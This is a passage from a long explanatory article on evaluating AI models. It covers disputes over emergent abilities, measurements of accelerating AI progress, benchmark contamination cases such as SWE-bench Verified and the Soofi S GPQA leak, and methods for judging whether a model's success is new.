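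The researchers say the cause remains open, but later recommend treating these models' errors as caused by sensitivity to surface wording. The test format is another possible cause. Models had to reply with a single letter, and the scoring program treated anything else as a failure. Random guessing gives 25% on four-option questions, so CodeLlama's 9.6% may reflect its trouble with the format more than its medical knowledge.

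Person-fit statistics also need a comparison group. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compared answers from people and language models on short scales of computer and mobile-device skills. Infit, a person-fit statistic, fell below 0.70 in 38% of human records and 43% of model records on the computer scale, and in 37% and 53% on the mobile scale. Because this cut-off flags more than a third of people, an infit below it is not enough on its own to show that a model's answers are abnormal.

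### The dispute over sudden jumps

All of these methods assume that past results help predict what a model will do next. Wei and colleagues challenged that assumption in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, and concluded that it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' improvement. In an example given by Krakauer and colleagues, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit addition problems right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

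Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of score had produced some of these jumps. Many tests give no credit for a nearly correct answer. Suppose all ten tokens of an answer must be right, and each has the same independent chance of being right. With 80% accuracy per token, the whole answer is right about 11% of the time. With 90% accuracy, that rises to about 35%, and with 99%, to about 90%. Accuracy per token improves by about the same amount at each step, but the score rises by 24 points and then by more than 55. Longer answers make the rise later and steeper, just as a tiny error rate can ruin a long Tower of Hanoi solution.

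The same arithmetic makes the addition results look less dramatic. For sums with three-digit answers, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% accuracy on each digit, if errors in the digits are independent. They are not quite, because one mistake in carrying can spoil several digits. But guessing would get only 10% of digits right, so the smallest model may already have had some ability to add that was not visible in its score of 1%. The two larger models also differed thirteenfold in size, and any improvement looks sudden if nobody tests the sizes in between.

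However, partial credit is not enough to determine what users should expect. An accountant can't use a total with one wrong digit, so the exact score, including its sudden jump, may be the one that matters. Partial credit can also reward something other than the ability being tested. A model that always gets the first digit right may be good at estimating but unable to add.

One reply to Schaeffer and colleagues is that some jumps remain even under continuous scoring. On this account, performance on certain tasks stays close to guessing until a model's pretraining loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text) falls below a threshold, and then starts to climb. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) lists these thresholds among the main points of dispute, and Krakauer and colleagues note that other studies have questioned how general the smooth curves are.

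Some researchers attribute the jumps to how larger models use prompts. According to work that Krakauer and colleagues cite, larger models get predictably better at learning from examples in the prompt, and further training makes them better at following instructions. A test that relies on either skill could then show a jump that has little to do with the ability it is meant to measure.

### Smooth and predictable are different things

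An ability can grow smoothly under some score without its growth being predictable, but the debate confuses the two. In the addition results, a straight line through the two smaller models' scores, plotted against the logarithm of model size, predicts that the largest model will get about 32% of the sums right. The logistic curve used in item response theory, fitted to the same two scores, predicts about 99%. The largest model got 80%. Both curves are smooth, and a forecaster who had only those two scores could not have known which to use.

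Developers can also sometimes predict a sudden jump. If they know that a task needs ten correct tokens and that accuracy per token is about to rise from 90% to 99%, they can expect the score to rise sharply. A threshold in pretraining loss could also help. Once one model has crossed it, developers can use scaling laws to estimate when another will. Before then, scores near zero give them little information about where the threshold lies.

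A forecaster has to commit to a score and a type of curve before seeing the result, so a smooth curve drawn afterward does not show that people were wrong to be surprised. For the same reason, testers who want early warning should record partial credit even on tasks where only perfect answers matter.

### What "emergent" should mean

Krakauer and colleagues think both sides are using the wrong concept of emergence. In physics, a property is emergent when a system reorganises so that a simpler description can predict its behaviour without tracking every part. Emergence in this sense need not involve an abrupt change. For example, engineers can predict the flow of water from its pressure and volume without following the molecules.

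They would therefore call a language model's ability emergent only if the model succeeds at the task and has formed new, compressed internal representations of the problem. For addition, this might be a general procedure for carrying digits rather than a large collection of special cases. As an example of better evidence, they cite unpublished work by Guth and Ménard on a kind of network common in image recognition. At a particular point in the error curve, the statistical structure of what the networks had learned also changed.

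*Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a physicist's review, also separates emergence from surprise. It defines an emergent property as one that the whole system has but its individual parts lack. Researchers have linked emergence with unpredictability and discontinuity, but nobody has established that either is necessary or sufficient for it.

Havlík, a philosopher, is more willing to call the abilities of language models emergent, and regards the dispute about scores as a distraction. He argues that these abilities arise from the interactions of many simple units in a system so sensitive that tiny changes can alter its behaviour. In one experiment he cites, changing a single starting weight by about one part in ten billion had as much effect as choosing all the weights afresh. Such sensitivity makes the details of a trained network hard to predict. Its abilities may be easier to predict, because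 two networks with very different weights can have almost the same overall score, as scaling laws require.

The stricter definition is hard to apply in testing because testers usually see only a model's answers, and cannot tell from them whether it has formed a compact internal procedure. An ability can also be useful or dangerous whether or not it meets that definition. Krakauer and colleagues themselves expect many of these models' capabilities to exceed people's, as calculators' did long ago in arithmetic.

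### When the trend changes

Even a good forecasting method fails if the rate of progress changes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for such a change in four measures of AI ability. The researchers compared eight types of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. They fitted each curve to the earlier data, checked its predictions against later results, and repeated the process as they added more data. Their main test was the size of the prediction errors up to six months ahead.

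Progress had sped up on three of the measures: Epoch's general index of capabilities, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics scores. A pair of straight lines, one for non-reasoning models and one for reasoning models, fit all three best. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit individual measures almost as well, so Epoch could not give a precise growth rate.

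The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers have not focused their training on this kind of task, but also notes that the data cover only about a year before reasoning models. The three measures on which progress sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, so the faster pace may not apply to other work.

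Epoch's winning description benefits from hindsight. The researchers knew that reasoning models had arrived in 2024 and gave them a separate trend line. Someone forecasting at the start of that year would not have known to do this. Testing curves on later data guards against some forms of overfitting, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the break in the trend.

Later in 2026, METR examined whether progress had sped up again at Anthropic. Its staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, including results from unreleased models. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI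 companies give it access and free use of their models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published estimate is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). After a year, a model on the new trend would look almost 11 months ahead of schedule to someone still using the old one, but the faster pace alone would explain its scores.

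The size of the change depends on how one measures it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analyses of the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when the data include models from other companies. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration is measurement error.

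Unreleased models help distinguish a single jump from a faster trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and progress otherwise continuing at the old rate. In that case, later models should stay a fixed distance ahead of the old trend, whereas if the trend is steeper, the distance should keep growing. Mowshowitz argues that the unreleased models rule out the single jump. He also reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected progress to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year.

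METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI's help with the research, although other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the redactions include the reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

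These uncertainties matter because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold that is met if progress reaches twice the earlier rate and AI is plausibly the cause. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values below and above that threshold. Cotra reads the assessment as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already passed the company's early-warning threshold. Later that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

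## Were the answers in the training data?

A model that had already seen the test would probably score far above every forecast. Test designers could once prevent this easily because they usually chose both the training data and the questions. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) describes how this changed. Developers now choose their own training data and often keep it private, while test designers publish their questions on the internet, where developers collect text. Test questions can therefore end up in the training data without anybody trying to cheat.

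### Forms of contamination

In the simplest case, the training data contains an exact copy of a question and its answer. It may also contain a reworded or translated copy. Other texts, such as a forum thread about the question or the release notes of a program that models must repair in the test, can reveal the answer without repeating the question. Developers also train models on text written by other models, and if the source material for that text includes test questions, the text will contain new versions of them. Answers that a system looks up during the test are a separate problem.

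Researchers call a training example a semantic duplicate of a test question if it is worded differently but learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. Training on semantic duplicates is called soft contamination, and it can happen without a leak. For example, one question in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* found the same exercise, with different code, in the training data of Olmo 3. Programmers have written that function many times, so the exercise could have ended up there without anyone copying it from the benchmark.

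### Searching the training data

If the training data is public, testers can search it for the questions. The usual method flags any passage that shares a long enough run of text with a question. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. A light rewording or a translation defeats this method. The Olmo 3 researchers ran several published filters on semantic duplicates they had already found. The best filter removed 6.5% of the duplicates of problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site. All the filters together removed 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

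The researchers had found the duplicates by embedding search. A program turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists, and then looks for the passages closest to each test question. They searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text, and asked a language model to judge the closest matches. Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, and so did 76% of the CodeForces problems. The search also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic, a benchmark on which the Olmo team had reported scores. The team has since fixed that error.

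The paper treats its figures as lower bounds, because the judge missed up to 30% of some kinds of duplicate and the search covered only part of the data. But false positives could make the CodeForces figure too high. On human-labelled pairs, the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates. A second model then rechecked the pairs the judge had flagged, but with 100 candidates per problem, a remaining error rate of just 1.4% would give 76% of problems a "duplicate" even if none existed. A safer figure is 28.4%, the share of problems whose closest match was a duplicate. False positives matter less for MBPP, because about 40% of its sampled candidates were duplicates.

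### Practising on half a benchmark

Finding duplicates does not show that they raise scores. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, an earlier version of the same paper. They split three benchmarks in half: MBPP, ZebraLogic and MuSR, which asks for multi-step reasoning about short stories. The researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies of one half, with worked solutions by the stronger model Claude Opus 4.5, and then tested it on both halves.

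| Benchmark | Before | After exact copies (practised / held-out half) | After reworded copies (practised / held-out half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% / 87.3% | 85.7–87.5% / 86.0–87.9% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4% / 43.4% | 28.0–39.2% / 28.4–36.8% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% / 48.8% | 55.1% / 53.6% |

On MuSR, the model improved as much on problems it had not been trained on as on those it had. Training on passages that were only similar to MuSR problems made little difference. Training on exact copies of MBPP problems mostly helped with those problems, as one would expect from memorisation, while training on reworded copies helped about equally with those problems and the ones left out of training.

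The researchers then tested what they considered a realistic share of contaminated data, replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with reworded MuSR problems. Olmo 3 scored 16.9 percentage points higher on the practised half, and 11.4 higher on the held-out half, than a model trained only on clean examples. Two Qwen models gained about 10 and 11 points on the held-out half. The share was high for MuSR, because the researchers based it on how often MBPP duplicates appear in Olmo 3's data. MBPP exercises are common programming tasks, and the search had found no MuSR duplicates.

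The researchers call the gain on held-out problems "shallow generalization" because it mostly failed to carry over to related benchmarks. Their evidence that the gain is shallow is weaker than their evidence for the gain itself. On the benchmark they paired with MuSR, Olmo 3 scored about 28% when guessing would give 24%, so the problems may have been too hard to show a modest improvement. The benchmark they paired with ZebraLogic contains science questions, not logic puzzles. After training on reworded MBPP problems, the model gained 11.7 points on HumanEval, a different programming benchmark, which was more than it gained on MBPP.

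The model could not have memorised answers to problems it had never seen, so it did learn something. It may have learned a way of working through MuSR problems, or just how to use what it already knew in the form the test requires. The improvement is real for anyone who wants MuSR-like problems solved, but it would be a mistake to read a 20-point gain on MuSR as an equal gain in general reasoning. Spiesberger and colleagues discuss the reply that developers can simply train on all common tasks, and accept that it has merit. But if a model does well on a task because its training covered it, that gives little reason to expect success on a task its training did not cover.

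### Planted copies of a mathematics test

Fine-tuning comes late in training and focuses on a few examples. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a test is instead mixed into a large amount of other text. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, they trained models from scratch on web text with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems with written solutions. The models had between 34 million and 344 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

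The team measured each model's loss, its error in predicting the text of the official solutions, and fitted a scaling law to it:

loss = E + C₀ × compute^−α

As computing power grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and leaves E, the "irreducible error". For models trained on clean data, E was 3.594. Almost all the models trained with a single copy of the test in their data had a loss below that. If the formula held indefinitely, a model trained on clean data could not reach a loss that low with any amount of computing power.

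But the single copy barely improved accuracy. Scores stayed near those of the clean models with up to 10 copies, then rose sharply at around 100. Loss measures how well a model predicts the exact wording of the official solutions, and a model can get better at this long before it can recite a whole solution without error. A test based on probabilities might therefore detect a single copy that has no effect on the published score.

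The hundred copies of the test set also made up a much larger share of the training text than their number suggests. They came to about 140 million tokens, roughly 2% of the text for the largest model and 20% for the smallest. In a training run of 27 trillion tokens, they would make up about five parts in a million. Larger models gained more from a given number of copies, but in further experiments they also lost the advantage more readily when the team added fresh text. We can't tell from either finding where the threshold lies for a model a thousand times the size.

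When the researchers reworded the problems or changed their numbers, accuracy fell back to almost zero, so the models had memorised the solutions rather than learned the mathematics. This result is easy to interpret because models this small can hardly do the mathematics at all. In a large model, memory and ability would both contribute to the score and be much harder to separate.

Sampling with more randomness also exposed the memorisation. A model's sampling temperature sets how often it picks a token other than the most likely one. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the accuracy of lightly contaminated models but cut that of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. A recited solution can go wrong at any token, and small chances of error add up over a long solution, as they do in the Tower of Hanoi.

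The chance of an error also changes as the model recites a solution. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the loss at token *t* roughly follows E + A × t^−α, with different constants from those in the scaling law. If E is well above zero, the chance of reciting the whole solution falls exponentially with length. If E is close to zero and α is greater than 1, the loss falls so quickly that the model keeps some chance of reciting a solution of any length. Raising the temperature lowers the effective α, so it disrupts long recitations first. Short memorized answers can survive, so raising the temperature is a poor check for memorization on tests that ask only for a letter or a number.

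Further training can hide contamination. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on MATH's separate training problems, test loss fell for models that had trained on the test fewer than 10 times and rose for those that had trained on it more often. Yet most of the fine-tuned models they checked got better at predicting solutions to altered problems. The heavily contaminated models were learning some mathematics while forgetting the test answers, and the forgetting had the larger effect on their test loss.

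### Testing the model when the data is private

Outsiders usually cannot search a commercial model's training data, so they must look for signs of contamination in its behaviour. They can give the model the start of a benchmark question and ask for the rest. Some models can recreate a benchmark's questions from its name alone, according to a finding by Golchin and Surdeanu cited in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025). A long, exact continuation is strong evidence of contamination if the text was not predictable, but failure is only weak evidence against it, because the model may need a different prompt or may have learned to avoid reciting text. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026) set out to examine whether recent models have such safeguards.

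Likelihood-based tests examine the probability a model gives to each token, on the theory that it gives higher probabilities to text it was trained on. They require access to those probabilities, and researchers disagree about how well they work. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* describes such methods as almost perfect on standard datasets. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* says that most methods fail on modern models, which are typically trained on each text only once, among trillions of tokens. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) adds that small changes in wording can change the result.

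Part of the disagreement may come from the comparison texts. If the texts the model was trained on come from one source and the other texts from another, a detector can look successful just by telling the sources apart. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, checked for this with a classifier that used only the texts, with no information about the model's behaviour. It could separate the two groups in all six comparisons that drew on different sources.

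Testers can check for memorised answers without examining the model's internals by writing a twin test, with new questions of the same kind and difficulty. If the model does much worse on the twin, it has probably memorised some of the original. Matching the difficulty is hard, but a more serious problem is that a twin can fail to reveal that the model has practised on the original questions. Olmo 3 did equally well on the MuSR problems it had practised and on the others, so a twin of MuSR would not have revealed the practice.

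Changing the numbers or names in existing questions takes less work, and it fully exposed the planted copies of the MATH benchmark. But the change can also make a model answer wrongly when it has never seen the original question, and a model that has memorised a method can still apply it to new numbers.

A question written after a model's training cutoff can't be in its training data, but it may repeat an older question that is. Such a test is useful only for a short time, because its questions can enter the next model's training data once they are published. Some researchers go further and train "vintage" models only on text from before a chosen date.

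### The end of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had published in August 2024. The benchmark contains 500 programming problems from real faults and requests in 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a description of the problem and the code as it stood before people fixed it. The model writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether the fix works and whether it has broken anything else. To select the problems, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and discarded those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests.

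According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. It selected the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers examined each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems.

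In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct fixes. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a working solution that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and covered more than the description did. The description of one problem in SymPy, a mathematics library, covered a single fault, but the tests came from a change that had repaired three. The audit also found other kinds of flaws.

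The flawed problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time. As with FrontierMath, flaws in the test may explain much of the apparent limit on the models' ability.

Some models did better on the flawed problems than they should have. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, required a new parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not mention. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote that Django might have added such a parameter around version 4.1, a detail from Django's release notes. A model cannot work out a name somebody else chose through programming skill alone, so the flawed test happened to be a good way to detect contamination.

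To look for more signs of memorisation, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models: a chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each problem's description, official fix and tests, and 15 turns to get details out of the model it was questioning. A separate model judged how much new information each answer contained. OpenAI published one striking example for each model, but some are more convincing than others.

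The evidence is strongest for Gemini, which recited details of a problem's description and official fix, including the line numbers, when given only the problem's identification number. GPT-5.2 produced its fix, which was to return early if the username or the password was missing, after a hint that the program "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". A good programmer might have guessed most of that. Claude quoted a comment and several lines of code word for word, but the official fix deleted those lines. They were already in the project's public code, and the test would have shown them to Claude anyway.

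OpenAI concluded that rising scores on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to it during training. That may be right, but the post does not report how many problems each model had memorised or estimate how many points this added. The benchmark's flawed tests also lower scores, while memorised fixes raise them. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination and no model reproduced a complete fix from memory.

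### Practice questions from the wrong list

Reworded test questions can easily slip into training data, as a case from July 2026 shows. A German consortium released Soofi S, an open model with about 30 billion parameters, and published its training data. The data included practice questions that were meant to be reworded from the training portions of 25 benchmarks. But outsiders who examined the data found reworded questions from GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, in both English and German.

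The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) explains the mistake. GPQA has no training portion, but its test questions are on the website Hugging Face under the default label "train", and the consortium's software chose its material by that label. The same error also put questions from three other benchmarks into the training data, though the consortium had not used those benchmarks to evaluate the model.

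The model's progress during training did not reveal the problem. Its score on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the test, rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4% over the affected phase, which was no more than the rise on some clean benchmarks. Before the discovery, the consortium had reported that Soofi S beat a model with the same architecture by 9.6 points on this test. Some of that lead may be genuine, but measuring how much would require training a second model on the same data without the GPQA questions.

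The consortium withdrew its GPQA results, recalculated the averages for all the models compared, and said that the ranking had not changed. Ellamind, a consortium member, also tested with questions it had kept private, and The Decoder says this confirmed the results. Results on private questions are good evidence against memorised answers, though the check would be more persuasive if someone outside the project had run it. Removing GPQA also does not address the practice questions that the consortium deliberately included. The MuSR experiment suggests that practising on questions of the same type can raise a score even when the data contains none of the real test questions.

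Project members argued that the episode vindicated their openness, since outsiders found the mistake only because they could read the data. The episode does not show that open models are more contaminated than closed ones, because the same fault in a closed model would have gone unnoticed and its score would have stood.

### When a contamination test finds nothing

A test may find no contamination because there is none or because it was too weak to notice. Shihab and colleagues worked out how to tell these apart in advance. They start with some questions the model has certainly seen and some it has not, and run the detector on both. Its efficacy, *e*, is the difference between the two average scores, divided by the standard deviation among the unseen questions. If an audit covers *m* questions and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, the smallest contaminated share it has an 80% chance of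 detecting is roughly

2.486 / (e × √m)

If seen questions score half a standard deviation higher than unseen ones, an audit of 500 questions can reliably detect contamination only when it affects at least about 22% of them. Detecting 5% contamination would take nearly 10,000 questions, more than most benchmarks contain. These figures are a rough guide. In the researchers' own trials, sample sizes calculated this way missed their target in all nine comparisons that passed the validity checks, and simulating the actual test in advance worked better.

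If exposure has left no trace in the behaviour that a detector measures, *e* is zero and adding more questions will not help. Rewording the questions brings *e* closer to zero. When the researchers planted test questions in the training data of a small model, exact copies left the clearest signal and paraphrases left a weaker one. They also cite a study of 25 models in which only 201 of 335 contamination verdicts were correct.

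When a model passes a contamination test, the report should therefore state what the test could have detected. A pass may justify saying there is no sign that the model can recite these 500 questions, but it almost never justifies saying that the model had never seen anything like them. Likewise, finding that a model has seen some of the questions does not show that it needed to see them to answer correctly. The planted copies of MATH, for example, had no visible effect on accuracy until there were a great many of them.

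### Forecasting

Questions about the future avoid most of these difficulties because the answers do not exist yet. But researchers who want quick results often run backtests instead, asking a model to forecast past events as though they had not happened yet. Information about the outcomes can then leak into the forecasts.

The model may have learned the outcome in training if its developers added text written after the stated cutoff. If it can search the web, limiting the search to pages with earlier dates is not enough, because people update old pages and search engines rank them partly by what later proved important. The choice of question can also be a clue, since somebody who writes a question today about whether a particular bank would survive last March probably picked that bank because of what happened to it.

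With live questions, the organisers record each forecast before the outcome is known, so the model cannot have memorised the answer. However, it might copy the odds from a betting market, or find that an outcome is already settled but not yet widely reported. If it copied the odds, its score would partly measure other people's judgement. Testers can check for this by comparing its forecasts with the odds available at the time.

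AI systems now do very well under these conditions. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that they had taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals finished 0.26 points per question ahead, which is a statistical tie. Their lead had been about 20 points in spring 2025.

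Memorised answers cannot explain that improvement. It could have come from better models, better search tools or better ways of combining forecasts, and the scores are not enough to tell which. A statistical tie does not prove that the two teams are equally good, but it does make a gap as large as the one in 2025 very unlikely.

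## How far from the training data must a success be to count as new?

A forecast recorded before an event can't be a memorised answer, but the method behind it may have been in the training data. For example, many published articles explain how to predict an election by averaging the polls. After ruling out a memorised answer, testers still have to ask how much of the model's method was already in its training data.

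A precedent for a success is any training material that contains the answer, a near copy of it, or the method needed. Precedents can range from close to distant, as they do for adding whole numbers.

| Closest precedent in the training data | Example of a success |
|---|---|
| The same answer | The model states that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050, as many books do |
| The same problem in other words | It counts the logs in a pile of 100 rows, with one log in the top row and one more in each row below |
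| The same method, used on other problems | It applies the known formula, n(n + 1)/2, to the numbers from 1 to 734 |
| The methods, but not this combination | It adds the numbers from 1 to 734 that are not multiples of 7, by subtracting one sum from another |
| Neither the answer nor the method | It discovers that pairing the first number with the last, the second with the second-last and so on gives equal totals |

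The further a success is from anything in the training data, the more it reveals about how the model will perform on unfamiliar problems. But the answer alone rarely shows how far that is. A model could count the logs by recalling the total of 5,050, by using the formula, or by adding 100 numbers one at a time.

### Where to draw the line

Whether a success counts as new depends partly on how finely methods are divided. Most teachers count solving a quadratic equation as one method, but someone who separates rearranging the equation, completing the square and taking a root counts three. If the division is fine enough, everything is a combination of known methods, because every proof consists of accepted steps and every program of existing instructions.

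One reason to draw a strict line, and count only new methods, is that the training data is so large that close precedents are common and hard to find, as the search of Olmo 3's data showed. A success that looks like a new combination may be an old one that nobody has located. A strict line also suits people who want to know whether AI can solve problems that no existing method can.

The case for counting new combinations of known methods as new is that most human research combines known methods too, and few people would say it discovers nothing. This lenient standard is also safer for judging misuse, because someone trying to make a weapon doesn't need a new method if a new combination of published ones will work.

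Before they see the result, testers should decide how different from the training data a success must be to count as new. They should then report the closest precedent they found as well as a verdict. Otherwise, sceptics and enthusiasts can each get the verdict they want by describing the method broadly enough to match earlier work or narrowly enough to match none. People who dispute the originality of an AI proof often disagree about how broadly to describe its method.

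### Tracing an answer to its sources

If the training data is public, testers can search it for text that an answer may have come from. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds long word-for-word matches between a model's output and its training data. A match can reveal a recited answer, but the tool can't detect a method that the model learned from differently worded examples.

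Influence functions can. They estimate how much more probable an answer would become if a given document counted slightly more in training:

influence ≈ ∇log p(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇log p(document)

Each ∇ term lists the changes to the model's parameters that would make that text more probable. H describes how sharply the training error rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. If similar changes would make both the document and the answer more probable, the influence is positive, even if the two share no words.

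In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The training passages that most influenced an output tended to share its words in small models, and more often its theme in larger ones.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on two models' answers to factual questions and simple mathematical reasoning problems. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only about 7% of the mathematics problems. For the 35-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37% and zero.

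Documents that influenced the models' answers to one mathematics problem also tended to influence their answers to problems of the same type with different numbers. Many of these documents showed how to do the calculation, in a formula or in computer code. This suggests that the models had learned a method and applied it to new numbers. But the 5 million documents were a small sample of the pretraining data, so a page with the exact answer could have been outside the sample. The influence scores are also approximations, because computing them exactly is impractical for a model of this size.

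### Removing the precedent

A more direct way to find out whether a model needed some of its training data is to remove that data and train the model again. Briakou and colleagues did this with two small versions of PaLM. Without translated passages to learn from, the larger model lost much less of its ability to translate than the smaller one did, so it must have relied partly on more distant precedents.

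Those precedents may still have been quite close. French, German, Spanish and Italian share many words and names with English, so text in one language offers clues to another. A language detector can also miss short translations, which then stay in the data. Both problems make the result a poor guide to Bengali, which shares far less with English. Removing text can also lower a score just by leaving less to learn from, so a fair comparison needs another model trained with the same amount of unrelated text removed.

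Researchers can sometimes identify the more distant precedents as well. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied phrases such as "a beautiful five days", which break the usual rule that "a" goes with a singular noun. They removed these phrases from the training text of small models, which still preferred the correct phrase to scrambled versions. When they also removed related phrases, such as "a few days", the models did worse. The models had apparently extended a pattern from common phrases to a rare one they had never seen.

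Repeating this kind of experiment on a leading model would mean paying to train it again from scratch. The experiment is affordable on small models, but the PaLM results suggest that they may depend more on close precedents than large models do.

### Changing the rules

Testers who can't search or change the training data can change the task instead. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base ten but 100 in base nine, where the columns stand for ones, nines and eighty-ones. The method is the same except that you carry at nine instead of ten. A model that has learned carrying as a general procedure should be able to adapt, while one that has mostly learned the results of base-ten sums should struggle.

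Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) created 11 pairs of tasks for *Reasoning or Reciting?*, each with an ordinary and an altered version. One altered version used a programming language that counted list positions from one instead of zero, and another swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops in chess. GPT-4 and the other models tested usually did much worse on the altered versions, though often better than chance. In arithmetic, the models tended to do better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11.

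A lower score might only mean that a model had misunderstood the new rule, so the researchers added simpler questions to check for this. In arithmetic, they asked the model for the next number when counting in the new base. A model that can count in base nine but can't add in it has understood the rule and failed to apply it.

Failure at base-nine addition does not show that a model merely recites. People who can add well also slip back into base ten, because habit interferes with a method they know. Success is ambiguous too, since a model can convert both numbers to base ten, add them and convert the answer back. Only the model's working could show whether it combined these familiar methods or carried at nine, and only if that working accurately records what the model did.

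### Counting combinations

Testers can also ask for so many combinations of skills that the training data is unlikely to contain them all. In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) listed 101 language skills, such as metaphor, red herring and self-serving bias, and 100 topics that are uncommon in ordinary text. They picked a few skills and a topic at random, then asked a model for a short passage on that topic that used all the skills. GPT-4 succeeded with five skills often enough for the researchers to conclude that it was combining them in ways it had not seen in training.

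There are about 79 million ways to choose five skills from 101, and 7.9 billion once the topic is included. But 10 trillion tokens of training text contain 200 billion passages of 50 tokens each, so the number of combinations alone does not show that most are missing from the text. The argument also depends on how rare the skills are.

Suppose each skill appears in one passage in 100 and the topic in one in 10,000, all independently. The expected number of times a given combination of skills and topic appears in the training data would be about 0.002, so a model that handles most combinations must be producing new ones. But if each skill appears in one passage in 20, the expected number rises to about six, and most combinations would already appear there. The number is higher still for skills that tend to occur together, such as irony and exaggeration.

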